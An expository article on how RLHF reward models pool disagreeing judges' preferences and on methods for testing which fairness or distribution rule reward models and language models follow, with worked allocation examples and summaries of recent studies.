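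In the three-option example, following a random judge on each of the three pairs gives an average total of 9.13 and an average minimum of 2.47. Choosing with the fitted probabilities of 57%, 57% and 63% gives the same two averages, even though all three probabilities are wrong. In a system like this, the maximin judges would gain nothing by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, because the average minimum would fall to 2.33.

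RLHF usually goes further than this, because its last step magnifies differences between scores. Suppose the original model is equally likely to propose each option, and training multiplies each option's probability by e^(βr), where r is the option's score and β = 10. The trained system proposes A 93% of the time if it uses the scores from the three-option fit, but with the scores from the five-option fit it proposes C 90% of the time and A 0.2% of the time. Neither result reflects how many judges support each option, since 60% of them put A first and nobody puts C first.

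How much this matters depends on how people disagree. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted separate preferences for each participant in four data sets. In choices about who should get a kidney or a food donation, people differed much more in the strength of their preferences than in the direction, so following a random person's judgment lost only a limited share of the best possible average utility. The 2,387 annotators who judged language model responses also disagreed about direction, and the pooled model left some of them worse off than choosing at random would have.

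## Correcting or replacing the pooled score

A developer who doesn't want the Borda count can change the loss function, replace the single score with something richer, or keep track of who gave each answer. To compare these repairs, take the earlier population of 60% sum judges and 40% maximin judges, and measure each judge's utility by the equal payoff that the judge considers just as good:

| Option | Sum judges | Maximin judges | Average |
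|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 1) | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| C (6, 3) | 4.5 | 3 | 3.9 |
| B (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If nobody makes mistakes, the majority's order is A, C, B, which reverses the order given by the average. The average on this scale gives the methods a definite target.

### Changing the loss

The standard loss rewards accurate predicted probabilities. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues uses the same anonymous comparisons but minimizes the share in which the losing option has the higher score. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it is the best fit under this estimator. *Differential Voting* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of loss determines which voting rule a reward model follows.

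In the example, the sign estimator ranks the options A, C, B. It gets 40% of the comparisons wrong, and no ranking could do better. Adding D (2, 5) and E (2.5, 4), which reversed the order of the first three options under the standard fit, does not change their order here. But the result is exactly the sum judges' ranking and does not reflect the preferences of the other 40% of judges.

Aouad and colleagues want to rank options by average utility, and they prove that the sign estimator does this if judges' utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. Symmetry means that for every judge who likes an option more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. When two options have the same average utility, these deviations cancel and the vote is tied. Raising one option's average then gives it a majority. The normal distribution, a common assumption in economic models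 of choice, is symmetric.

Two camps of judges can be symmetric too, but only if they are the same size. In one of Aouad and colleagues' examples, half the judges put weights of 2 and −1 on two features and the other half put weights of 0 and 1, so the average weights are 1 and 0. The sign estimator recovers the direction of this average, while the standard fit is off by about 13 degrees because it gives too little weight to the half with stronger preferences.

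A 60–40 split of sum and maximin judges is not symmetric. Suppose the judges choose by the logistic model, with the differences in the table multiplied by 5 so that they rarely make mistakes. A then gets 59.6% of the votes against B, and the sign estimator puts A first even though B has the higher average. The estimator makes this error whenever the share of sum judges is between about 50.3% and 75%. At exactly 50% it is right, but B wins by so little that confirming the result would take roughly 90,000 answers about this one pair. Less careful judges would help, because how often they make mistakes depends on how strongly they feel. Without the factor of 5, A gets 46% of the votes and the estimator correctly ranks the options B, C, A.

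The sign estimator also fails on the example Aouad and colleagues use to show how the standard method fails, because the option that 70% of judges mildly favor and 30% strongly oppose still wins a slight majority of the votes. Real populations could easily be lopsided in this way. For example, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk found three types among Swiss students, each with a different share, whereas a symmetric distribution over three types would give at least two of them equal shares.

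Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator without imposing symmetry. They took 200 "digital twins", language-model personas built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions, and had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each persona was to prefer one reply over the other in 43,834 pairs. They fitted a set of weights to each persona and treated the average weights as the truth. With about 200,000 simulated choices, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63 degrees for the standard method and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The standard method ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator.

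The improvement is substantial, but 41 degrees is still a large error. The personas also disagreed only mildly, as two personas' probabilities for the same pair differed by 10 percentage points on average. When the researchers multiplied the variance of the personas' weights by twelve, the disagreement rates rose to 18% and 11%. That test made the differences larger but didn't make the camps more lopsided, so it doesn't cover the 60–40 case.

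The method also has practical drawbacks. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The loss is a step function, which ordinary training can't minimize, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpen. The last step of RLHF uses the gaps between scores, but these gaps carry no information because the loss depends only on the order of the scores.

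Response times offer a way around symmetry. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that a judge accumulates evidence at a rate equal to the strength of their preference, and answers when the evidence reaches a boundary. The method uses anonymous choices and response times to estimate the boundary and then the average strength of preference. In the example, it would find that B leads A by 0.6 on average. But it assumes that all judges share one boundary, and a judge who reads more carefully than others would violate that assumption.

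### A spread of scores for each option

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, also uses anonymous comparisons. Instead of one score, it gives each option a range of possible scores. In the simpler version, option a has a mean μₐ and a standard deviation σₐ, and

P(a over b) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. The spread is meant to capture hidden context, such as differences between judges, and it should remain even with unlimited data.

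To summarize the effect of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within options).

A value near 1 means that the options themselves account for most of the variation in scores. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 0.53 for the two combined. In the second version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The method therefore detected the mixture of aims without any labels for them.

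The spread can also guide training. When the researchers compared responses by the bottom 1% of their score distributions instead of the mean, the second version rated the harmful response higher on 13% of the prompts designed to trick a chatbot, down from 32%. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%.

In the example with options A, B and C, the method detects disagreement but doesn't show which option people disagree about. One solution gives A a wide spread and the other two almost none, and it matches all three 60–40 splits as closely as we like. Another gives B the wide spread instead and fits just as well. r² is about 0.04 in both. A cautious developer who ranks options by their worst plausible scores would reject A under the first solution and B, the equal division, under the second. Adding options D and E resolves the ambiguity, because only a wide spread for A can fit all ten splits.

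Even then, the spread doesn't show why A is controversial. The same comparisons could come from a population in which 40% of judges follow maximin, or from one in which every judge applies maximin 40% of the time and the sum rule otherwise. The second recipient never has the larger payoff in A, B or C, so 40% of judges might instead favor that person. The formula also treats the scores of two options as independent draws, although a maximin judge who dislikes A will also dislike C. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the method estimates the true distribution of utilities.

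### A set of reward functions

A set of complete rankings preserves links between options that are lost when each option has its own separate spread. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer one response equals the share of judges who prefer it. The method doesn't need judge identifiers, but in practice it needs several votes on each pair to estimate those shares.

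Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally hard in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε functions are enough for an average squared error of at most ε. Their training method adds functions one at a time, fitting each new one to the remaining errors and then readjusting all the weights. On four data sets, two to four functions had a lower error than is possible by always choosing the response that a single reward function scores higher.

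That is a low bar, because a function that always chooses the majority's option has a squared error of 0.16 on a 60–40 pair. But a Bradley-Terry model also produces probabilities, which have an average squared error of only about 0.001 in the three-option example. The stronger argument for a set of functions is that each one can represent a coherent point of view.

Those points of view need not belong to anyone. Both of these populations produce a 60–40 split on every pair:

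| Ranking | Actual judges | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 60% | 20% |
| A, B, C | 0% | 40% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 40% |
| B, C, A | 40% | 0% |

Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim for any calibrated set of functions, not the true one. The difference matters when a system picks one function from the set at random, according to the weights, and follows it. The system would propose B 40% of the time with the actual rankings, but with the alternative it would propose C 40% of the time, although no judge ranks C first.

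Restricting the form of the distribution rules can remove the ambiguity. No power mean with equal weights ranks the options in the order A, B, C. If every function in the set must be such a power mean, the only solution is a 60% camp with exponents above about 0.70 and a 40% camp with exponents below −1. We can then identify both camps and their sizes from the comparisons, though not their exact exponents. A neural network that scores text is not restricted to power means.

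Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, more modestly use anonymous comparisons to set an upper limit on the share of judges who could rank each option first. Judges choose their favorite in every comparison that includes it, so the share who favor an option can't exceed its lowest win rate. The limits are 60% for A and 40% each for B and C. A system that chose options in proportion to these limits would pick A 43% of the time and B and C 29% each. This keeps the maximin judges from being ignored, but it also gives C a share that no group of judges asked for.

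### Grouping judges

With judge identifiers, a developer can look for the camps directly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every judge to the model that best predicts that judge's choices, refits each model to the judges assigned to it, and repeats. Sum and maximin judges disagree about every pair of A, B and C, so even a few answers from each judge would separate the two camps.

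Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated users with two sets of preferences, and the algorithm sorted them all correctly after four rounds. They also tested a single reward model without sorting users into groups. It predicted 70% of one group's choices when the two groups were the same size, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large.

Grouping works less well when each judge answers only a few questions and preferences vary continuously. In a digital-twin experiment with five questions per simulated user, Aouad and colleagues found that fitting two groups improved on the standard fit, but fitting three or five did worse than fitting two. The sign estimator, which does not use user identifiers, beat all of them.

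### Maximin over judges

Once the groups have separate reward models, the developer still has to combine them. Chakraborty and colleagues use a maximin method, which repeatedly finds the group that the current system serves worst and trains the system to do better for it. In a test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated judges wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin method produced positive, short ones. *MPO* (2025) notes that this kind of training can be unstable and that using several reward models requires a lot of computation.

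The developer chooses this maximin as the pooling rule. It protects the least satisfied group of judges, not the worst-off recipient. If every judge follows the sum rule, maximin over judges selects A, which leaves one recipient with 1. If every judge follows maximin over recipients, averaging their scores is enough to select B. An equal division from a system trained with maximin over judges is therefore not evidence that most judges wanted equality.

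The rule also requires comparing one group's scores with another's, which choices alone don't allow. Adding 4 to all of the maximin judges' scores leaves every choice probability unchanged, but it reverses the result:

| Option | Sum judges | Maximin judges | Lower score | Maximin judges plus 4 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

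Maximin over groups selects B before the change and A afterward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this problem, which rules out both maximin and the product. Weighted sums still need a common unit, and the logistic model supplies one only by treating how consistently people choose as a measure of how strongly they feel. The paper also acknowledges that a policy maker might have good reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

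### Correcting toward the average

The same paper tries to recover the average with as little information about judges as possible. It needs pairs of answers that came from the same person. From these it estimates how much judges differ, and it corrects the predicted probability:

P(a over b) ≈ σ(d) + ½ × σ″(d) × V.

Here σ is the logistic function, σ″ is its second derivative, d is the average difference in scores and V is the variance of that difference across judges.

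Suppose the sum judges prefer A to B by 1 point on the logistic scale and the maximin judges prefer B by 3. The true average favors B by 0.6. A standard fit to this pair gives B a lead of 0.17, and the correction raises it to about 0.32. The correction closes only about a third of the gap here because its formula is an approximation that works best when judges differ little. No such correction is possible if the judges never make mistakes.

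When every group has judged every pair, the paper's exact method keeps only the pairs on which all groups agree. In the example, one judge from each group would agree 29% of the time, and 88% of those agreements would favor B. The odds among the agreements give the sum of the two groups' preferences, and so their average if the groups count equally. But if both groups' preferences were five times as strong, the judges would agree less than 1% of the time, and the method would discard nearly all the data. The paper proves that with more than three groups, no method of this direct kind can use the disagreements and still reach the right answer.

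The researchers tested the exact method on chatbot responses with three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores may be more practical, because it uses all the answers.

### Adapting to a new judge

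Fixed groups don't work well for a judge who belongs to none of them. For example, a judge who follows the product rule ranks C first, B second and A third. This judge agrees with the maximin group in preferring B to A, and with the sum group in preferring C to B. A system with only those two groups' reward models would have to treat one of these answers as a mistake.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a model that infers a new judge's preferences from a few of that judge's choices, without retraining. In simulations, a version based on GPT-2 predicted 93% of choices for judges like those in its training data but only 69% for a new kind of judge. Adding response times changed these figures to 91% and 88%. In data from 42 people choosing between gambles over snacks, response times raised accuracy from 63% to 71% when the model had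 16 example choices from each new person.

Sun and colleagues prove that a one-layer model cannot adapt to individual judges from choices alone if it has to decode every judge's answers with the same linear formula. They describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible, but their proof does not cover more flexible methods. Such a method could succeed, because under the logistic model enough varied comparisons identify one judge's weights.

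Personal reward models also don't resolve decisions that need a single answer for everyone. A chatbot can give different advice to a judge who wants the largest total and a judge who wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible. But when a charity has one grant to divide, someone still has to decide how much each judge's view should count.

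## Testing which rule a trained model follows

A reward model is in some ways easier to test than a person because it gives the same text the same score every time and can score thousands of allocations in an afternoon. But it scores written descriptions of payoffs, so the test has to show whether the scores depend on the amounts people receive or on the words around them.

### Scoring written allocations

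Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so the test uses one prompt with many possible answers. The prompt might ask which of several plans a charity should carry out for villages A and B. The answers differ only in the amounts, as in "Choose the plan that gives village A $1,000 and village B $200." *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) puts some of Charness and Rabin's choices to language models in a similarly bare format. In one of them, "Left" gives Person A 400 and Person B 600, "Right" gives Person A 700 and Person B 300, and the prompt adds no story that could favor either option.

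The developer should first check that the scores respond to the amounts. With payoffs in hundreds of dollars, (6, 6) should score higher than (5, 5), and (10, 3) higher than (10, 2). In *LLM economicus*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) similarly checked that a language model could work out both players' payoffs before fitting the Fehr-Schmidt formula to its choices.

The next step is to score (10, 2) and then a series of growing equal splits, until one of them overtakes it. That crossing is the reward model's indifference point. For a power mean, a crossing at 4.47 means p = 0 and a crossing at 3.33 means p = −1. But one crossing fits other families too. The gap rule, which subtracts b times the gap from the total, also puts it at 4.47 if b is 0.38. The developer can therefore use the first crossing to fit each candidate rule and then compare what the fitted rules predict for other outcomes:

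| Outcome | Change from (10, 2) | Crossing under the product rule | Crossing under the gap rule, b = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | none | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| (100, 20) | ten times as much for everyone | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| (20, 1) | wider gap, same product | 4.47 | 6.87 |
| (20, 12) | 10 more for everyone | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| (10, 10, 2, 2) | twice as many recipients | 4.47 | 4.98 |

The second row can't distinguish the two rules, but it can rule out both if a model treats $10,000 and $2,000 differently from $1,000 and $200. Crossings depend only on which score is higher, so they aren't affected by the size of the lead, which partly reflects how consistently the judges chose.

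A reward model might also give a bonus to any answer in which the same number appears twice. To check for this, the developer can compare (5, 5) with (5.1, 4.9). The values of these two outcomes differ by at most 1% under both rules in the table, so a large drop in the score would suggest that the model is rewarding the repeated number. The developer then repeats the whole test with different sentences, names and currencies, with the richer village listed second, and with the same allocations inside longer answers.

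### When the scores follow no rule

Economists usually test for a stable ranking by looking for contradictions, as in the budget experiments. A reward model passes that test automatically if each allocation has one fixed text, because the model gives each text a single score and numbers can't form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that this is true even when the judges' pooled choices form a cycle, in which case the scores fit the choices badly.

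Dong and colleagues also show that equal scores can be misleading. A reward model turns a text into a list of features, then computes a score from them. In one of their examples, the list keeps only one of the two features that distinguish three responses. Two of the responses then get the same score, although judges choose one over the other in two-thirds of comparisons. So a model that scores (10, 2) and (4, 4) equally may be missing the difference between them. If its scores hardly change as the equal split grows from 3 to 6, the point where the two scores cross means very little.

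Useful contradictions come from changes that shouldn't matter. If (10, 2) crosses at 3.33 with one sentence and at 5.24 with another that has the same meaning, the implied exponents are −1 and 0.5, and, as with a human judge, an average would describe neither. A developer could reasonably conclude that a reward model has no stable distribution rule if any of these is true:

- Its scores often fail to rise when every recipient gets more.
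- Rewording the sentence or swapping the villages moves the crossing for (10, 2) across much of the range from 2 to 6, the values under maximin and the sum rule.
- The best-fitting rule ranks new pairs no better than a shortcut such as always preferring the more equal outcome.

How much the exponent may move is a judgment call, so the developer should set the cutoffs before seeing the results. A consistent effect of wording doesn't count against the model. If describing payoffs as losses lowers the exponent by a similar amount in every version of the test, the model has a rule that depends on the framing, and the developer can report one exponent for each framing. Even if an exponent is perfectly stable, it may be a product of pooling the judges that none of them used.

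### An experiment with a known answer

The test would be more convincing if researchers had first tried it on a reward model whose correct rule they knew. None of the studies discussed here trains a reward model on allocation choices made by a known rule and then checks whether the model has learned that rule.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, come closest, though they studied risk aversion in a language model rather than equity trade-offs in a reward model. They fine-tuned an open model toward preset levels of risk aversion in choices between investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and the model's choices then matched the targets closely. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, likewise report that retraining against a formal utility model shifted a frontier model's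 measured preferences. Training can therefore teach a model a simple rule about numbers. But in both studies the researchers supplied the utility function, whereas a reward model has to infer it from comparisons.

The missing experiment would require fairly few resources. Researchers could train a reward model on 20,000 comparisons between written allocations, answered by a simulated judge with p = −1 and τ = 5. They would then run the test with amounts, sentences and numbers of recipients absent from the training data. If the model has learned the rule, its crossing point should be near 3.33 for (10, 2) and near 1.90 for (20, 1). Repeating the experiment with exponents of 1, 0 and −5, and with a judge who follows the gap rule, would show whether the test can distinguish the rules.

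The researchers should also fit a power mean directly to the same 20,000 comparisons. If the direct fit gives an exponent of −1 and the reward model's crossings do not, the data were sufficient to identify the rule, but the reward model failed to learn it. If the direct fit also fails, the questions were poorly chosen.

Two harder versions of this test would be closer to practice. In the first, allocation comparisons make up only 1% of a large data set that is otherwise about tone, accuracy and format. In the second, 60% of the simulated judges follow the sum rule and 40% follow maximin, as in the earlier example where adding two options moved (9, 1) from first place to third. That predicted shift assumes a separate score for every option, and a neural network that reads text might not show it.

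### What pretraining contributes

A stable exponent may not have come from the judges. A reward model starts out as a language model trained on a huge amount of text, and some of its preferences may date from that training.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports good evidence of this in ten public reward models, each built on either Llama or Gemma. Christian and colleagues had the models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". When the question asked for something good, the Llama-based models also ranked fairness-related words higher. The same split between achievement and relationships appeared in the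 word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models, before any training on comparisons.

They then trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. With that much data, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two.

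These results show how models rank words, so a model that ranks "fairness" highly may still not prefer (5, 5) to (10, 2). But they suggest that pretraining could matter even more for distribution rules. If tens of thousands of general comparisons don't remove such broad differences, a few hundred comparisons about dividing money may have little effect on how the model ranks allocations.

A developer can measure that effect by training a second reward model from the same starting point without the allocation comparisons. If (10, 2) crosses at 3.3 in the full model and at 3.4 in the second, the exponent of about −1 came almost entirely from pretraining or from comparisons about other things. If the second model crosses at 5.5, the judges' choices about allocations made a large difference. The developer can also train a different base model on the same data, because a rule that came from the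 judges should appear in both.

### Searching for a language model's exponent

Most of the published evidence is about the language models that people use, not the reward models behind them. The two can differ greatly, because RLHF only reweights the original model's outputs, ideally by e^(βr). If a model proposes an equal split 60% of the time before training and 90% afterward, the reward was higher for the equal split by 1.8/β. If it proposes the equal split 90% of the time both before and after, the model looks egalitarian even though the reward was the same for equal and unequal splits.

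In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the exponents of four language models: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. The outcomes are losses, so larger exponents give more weight to the largest losses. An exponent of 1 is still the sum rule, and an infinite exponent means minimizing the worst loss. For example, the losses (10, 2) are better than (7, 7) for exponents below about 1.8 and worse for exponents above it.

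The method narrows the range of possible exponents with each answer, much like the search for a human judge's exponent. It measures the width of the range by how much the value of the same outcome can differ when calculated with the exponents at its two ends. With two equally weighted groups and losses between 0 and 1, the difference can be as much as 0.21 between exponents 1 and 2, but at most 0.07 between 10 and infinity. The search therefore devotes few questions to distinguishing large exponents.

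Becquey and colleagues prove that halving the permitted error takes only about one more question, and that no other method can do much better. When there are many equally weighted groups and the true exponent is between q and p, the number of questions grows in proportion to log(log(p/q)/ε), where ε is the permitted error. In their experiments, with ε set to 0.0001, the search took at most 10 questions on average and never more than 25.

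The result depended on where the search began. Becquey and colleagues ran 100 searches from p = 1 and 100 from infinity on each model, with different group weights in different runs. In a scenario about disaster relief, all four models ended up close to the sum rule when the search began at p = 1, and they tended to look more egalitarian when it began at infinity. A model with a fixed exponent would give about the same answer from either starting point, so these models may not have one, even though the estimates are given to four decimal places.

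Becquey and colleagues suspect that the models stick to whatever position the first questions seem to favor, and they suggest mixing in random dilemmas to prevent this. The search may also contribute. It treats every answer as correct, so one early answer that doesn't fit the model's other choices could leave the search in the wrong part of the range permanently. Becquey and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes answers more repeatable but doesn't make them fit an exponent. They also found that Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 were closer to the sum rule than Llama 4 in the disaster scenario, but such differences between models are hard to interpret when the starting point matters so much.

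The same search would be more informative with a reward model, which scores each text separately, so earlier questions can't influence later answers. If searches from the two ends still gave different results, it would probably be because the scores don't fit a power mean.

The order of the options is another problem for language models, which are usually shown both at once. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments. The models ranked the investments consistently and almost always preferred a higher return at the same risk. But how strongly a model preferred an option could change when that option was moved within the list or when a clearly worse third option was added. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent, but most of the comparisons in an efficient search are of that kind.

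If being listed first adds a fixed amount to an option's log-odds, asking in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes it. For example, if the log-odds of choosing the equal split are 0.9 when it comes first and −0.3 when it comes second, the preference is 0.3 and being listed first adds 0.6. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, found that GPT's decisions on budget sets, including decisions about other people's payoffs, were more consistent than those of human participants. But a model that is consistent in one format can give different answers in another, so this check is still necessary.

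### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some studies describe language models as strongly averse to inequality. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), most of the ten open-weight models tested offered about half when dividing a pot of money with another player. In *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), 15 of 16 models leaned toward equal pay when balancing it against a company's revenue.

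In other studies, language models seemed to favor efficiency. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely divided a set of goods as equally as possible, although people often did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated that three newer models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, gave almost no weight to gaps between payoffs.

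The tasks were very different:

| Study | Task | What equality costs | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | Split a pot with another player | None of the total | Mostly equal splits |
| Fish and colleagues | Assign work, with both goals stated | About 30% of company revenue, but none of the workers' total pay | 15 of 16 models lean toward equality |
| Hosseini and Khanna | Divide goods as fairly as possible | Often some of the total | Rarely the most equal division, except from a menu |
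| Abels and colleagues | Choose payoffs for oneself and a partner | Often some of the total | Almost no weight on gaps |

In the first task, as in the ordinary dictator game, splitting equally doesn't reduce the total, so even a slight dislike of gaps is enough to produce an equal split. A judge with only a slight dislike of gaps would choose the larger total if equality noticeably reduced it. A single rule, such as a power mean with p = 0.95, could therefore produce both the equal splits that Cook and colleagues saw and the near-zero weight on gaps that Abels and colleagues estimated. The studies tested different models, so we can't tell whether any one model does both.

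Cook and colleagues nevertheless report that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. They fitted a version of the Fehr-Schmidt formula in which α is the penalty for being ahead rather than behind. Converted from the logarithms they report, the estimates of α range from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, except for Llama 4 Maverick's, which is 0.17. They cite human averages between 0.4 and 0.5 for the two penalties.

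The evidence that most of these models tend to split equally is much better than the evidence for the high α values, which imply that the models put several times as much weight on equality as people do. Any α above 0.5 makes an equal split the best choice, so the models' typical offers cannot distinguish an α of 1.5 from one of 3.7. Only the spread of the offers can separate these values, and that depends on assumptions about random error. An α above 1 also implies that a player who is ahead would destroy some of their own money just to narrow the gap, which the models had no chance to do in this game.

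The equal splits also depended on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot when it advised a player, but offered about 44% when it acted as that player in an otherwise similar description. Llama 4 Scout changed by almost the same amount, while Gemma 3 offered nothing in either role. When Cook and colleagues rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The models' preferences need not be unstable, since it would be strange for a trader to give money away to an institution, but an exponent measured in one setting may not apply in another.

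*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal representations that increases giving in the dictator game when the model's activity is pushed along it. Giving increased both when the recipient got a quarter of a unit for each unit given and when the recipient got four. This looks like a greater weight on the other person, because a lower exponent would have reduced giving when the recipient got four.

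In each of 30 rounds of the test by Fish and colleagues, a model assigned four tasks of different sizes to four workers. Pay depended only on the size of the task, but the company earned up to 19 times as much per unit of work from the most productive worker as from the least. The workers' total pay was the same for every assignment, so anyone who cared only about the workers and disliked inequality at all would equalize their pay. Efficiency in this test is the company's revenue, so a score can't be converted into an exponent for dividing money among people.

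On a scale from 0 for equal pay to 1 for maximum revenue, GPT-4.1 scored 0.00, Claude 4.5 Opus 0.01, GPT-5 0.23 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.69. Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models could pursue each goal alone, and all but Gemini 1.5 Pro did this well. Most models were consistent between runs, but some capable ones were not. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, but each of its 18 runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so the average combines two different solutions. The prompt named equal pay as one of the two goals, so the scores measure how models handle an explicit request for both, not how much they would value equality if the prompt didn't ask for it.

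Hosseini and Khanna found that the models mostly maximized the total unless the prompt asked for fairness. When it did, the models often chose divisions in which nobody would prefer another person's share, but seldom the most equal division. People given the same problems more often put equality first.

Producing a fair division is harder than recognizing one. There are 27 ways to divide three items between two people if some can be left unused, and 4,096 ways to divide six items among three people. When Hosseini and Khanna instead offered a menu of finished divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal one. The low rate of equal divisions may therefore partly reflect difficulty with the search, and newer models may do better. Scoring by a reward model is more like choosing from a menu, because the model only has to judge a finished answer.

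Whether a model chooses the most equal division can also be a poor guide to the exponent. In the same example, one division gives each person a value of 35 and leaves an item unused, while another gives them 45 and 65. No power mean would favor the first, since both people are better off under the second. A model that avoids such divisions might still be quite averse to inequality, in that it is willing to give up some of the total to help whoever has less.

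In all these estimates, a mistake can look like a preference. A model might contribute little to a shared fund because it gives little weight to other players' payoffs, or because it fails to plan ahead. To separate these explanations, Abels and colleagues estimate the weights on each player's payoff, the gap between payoffs and an environmental outcome together with several kinds of error, including random choices, shortsighted planning and a tendency to repeat the previous action.

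The tests used 15 sets of one-off choices, including budget sets like those in the human experiments, and three games of up to five rounds. In the one-off choices, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's, and almost no weight to the gap between the two, which is close to the sum rule. In the games, they gave almost no weight to either their partner's payoff or the gap. In the final round of a game, when there were no later rounds to plan for, the models consistently took more for themselves than estimates from the one-off choices predicted.

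Abels and colleagues also gave the models written instructions to hold particular preferences, then tried to recover those preferences from the models' choices. This is the closest experiment to a known-rule test with current language models. Instructions to care only about reducing the gap, or only about increasing it, produced average estimates from the games of 0.98 and −0.99, against targets of 1 and −1. A moderate target of −0.5 produced an estimate of −0.27. When an estimate differs from its target, it isn't clear whether the model failed to follow the instruction or the method inferred the wrong preference from its choices. Training a reward model on a simulated judge's choices would avoid part of this problem, because researchers could inspect every comparison and fit the rule to the data directly.
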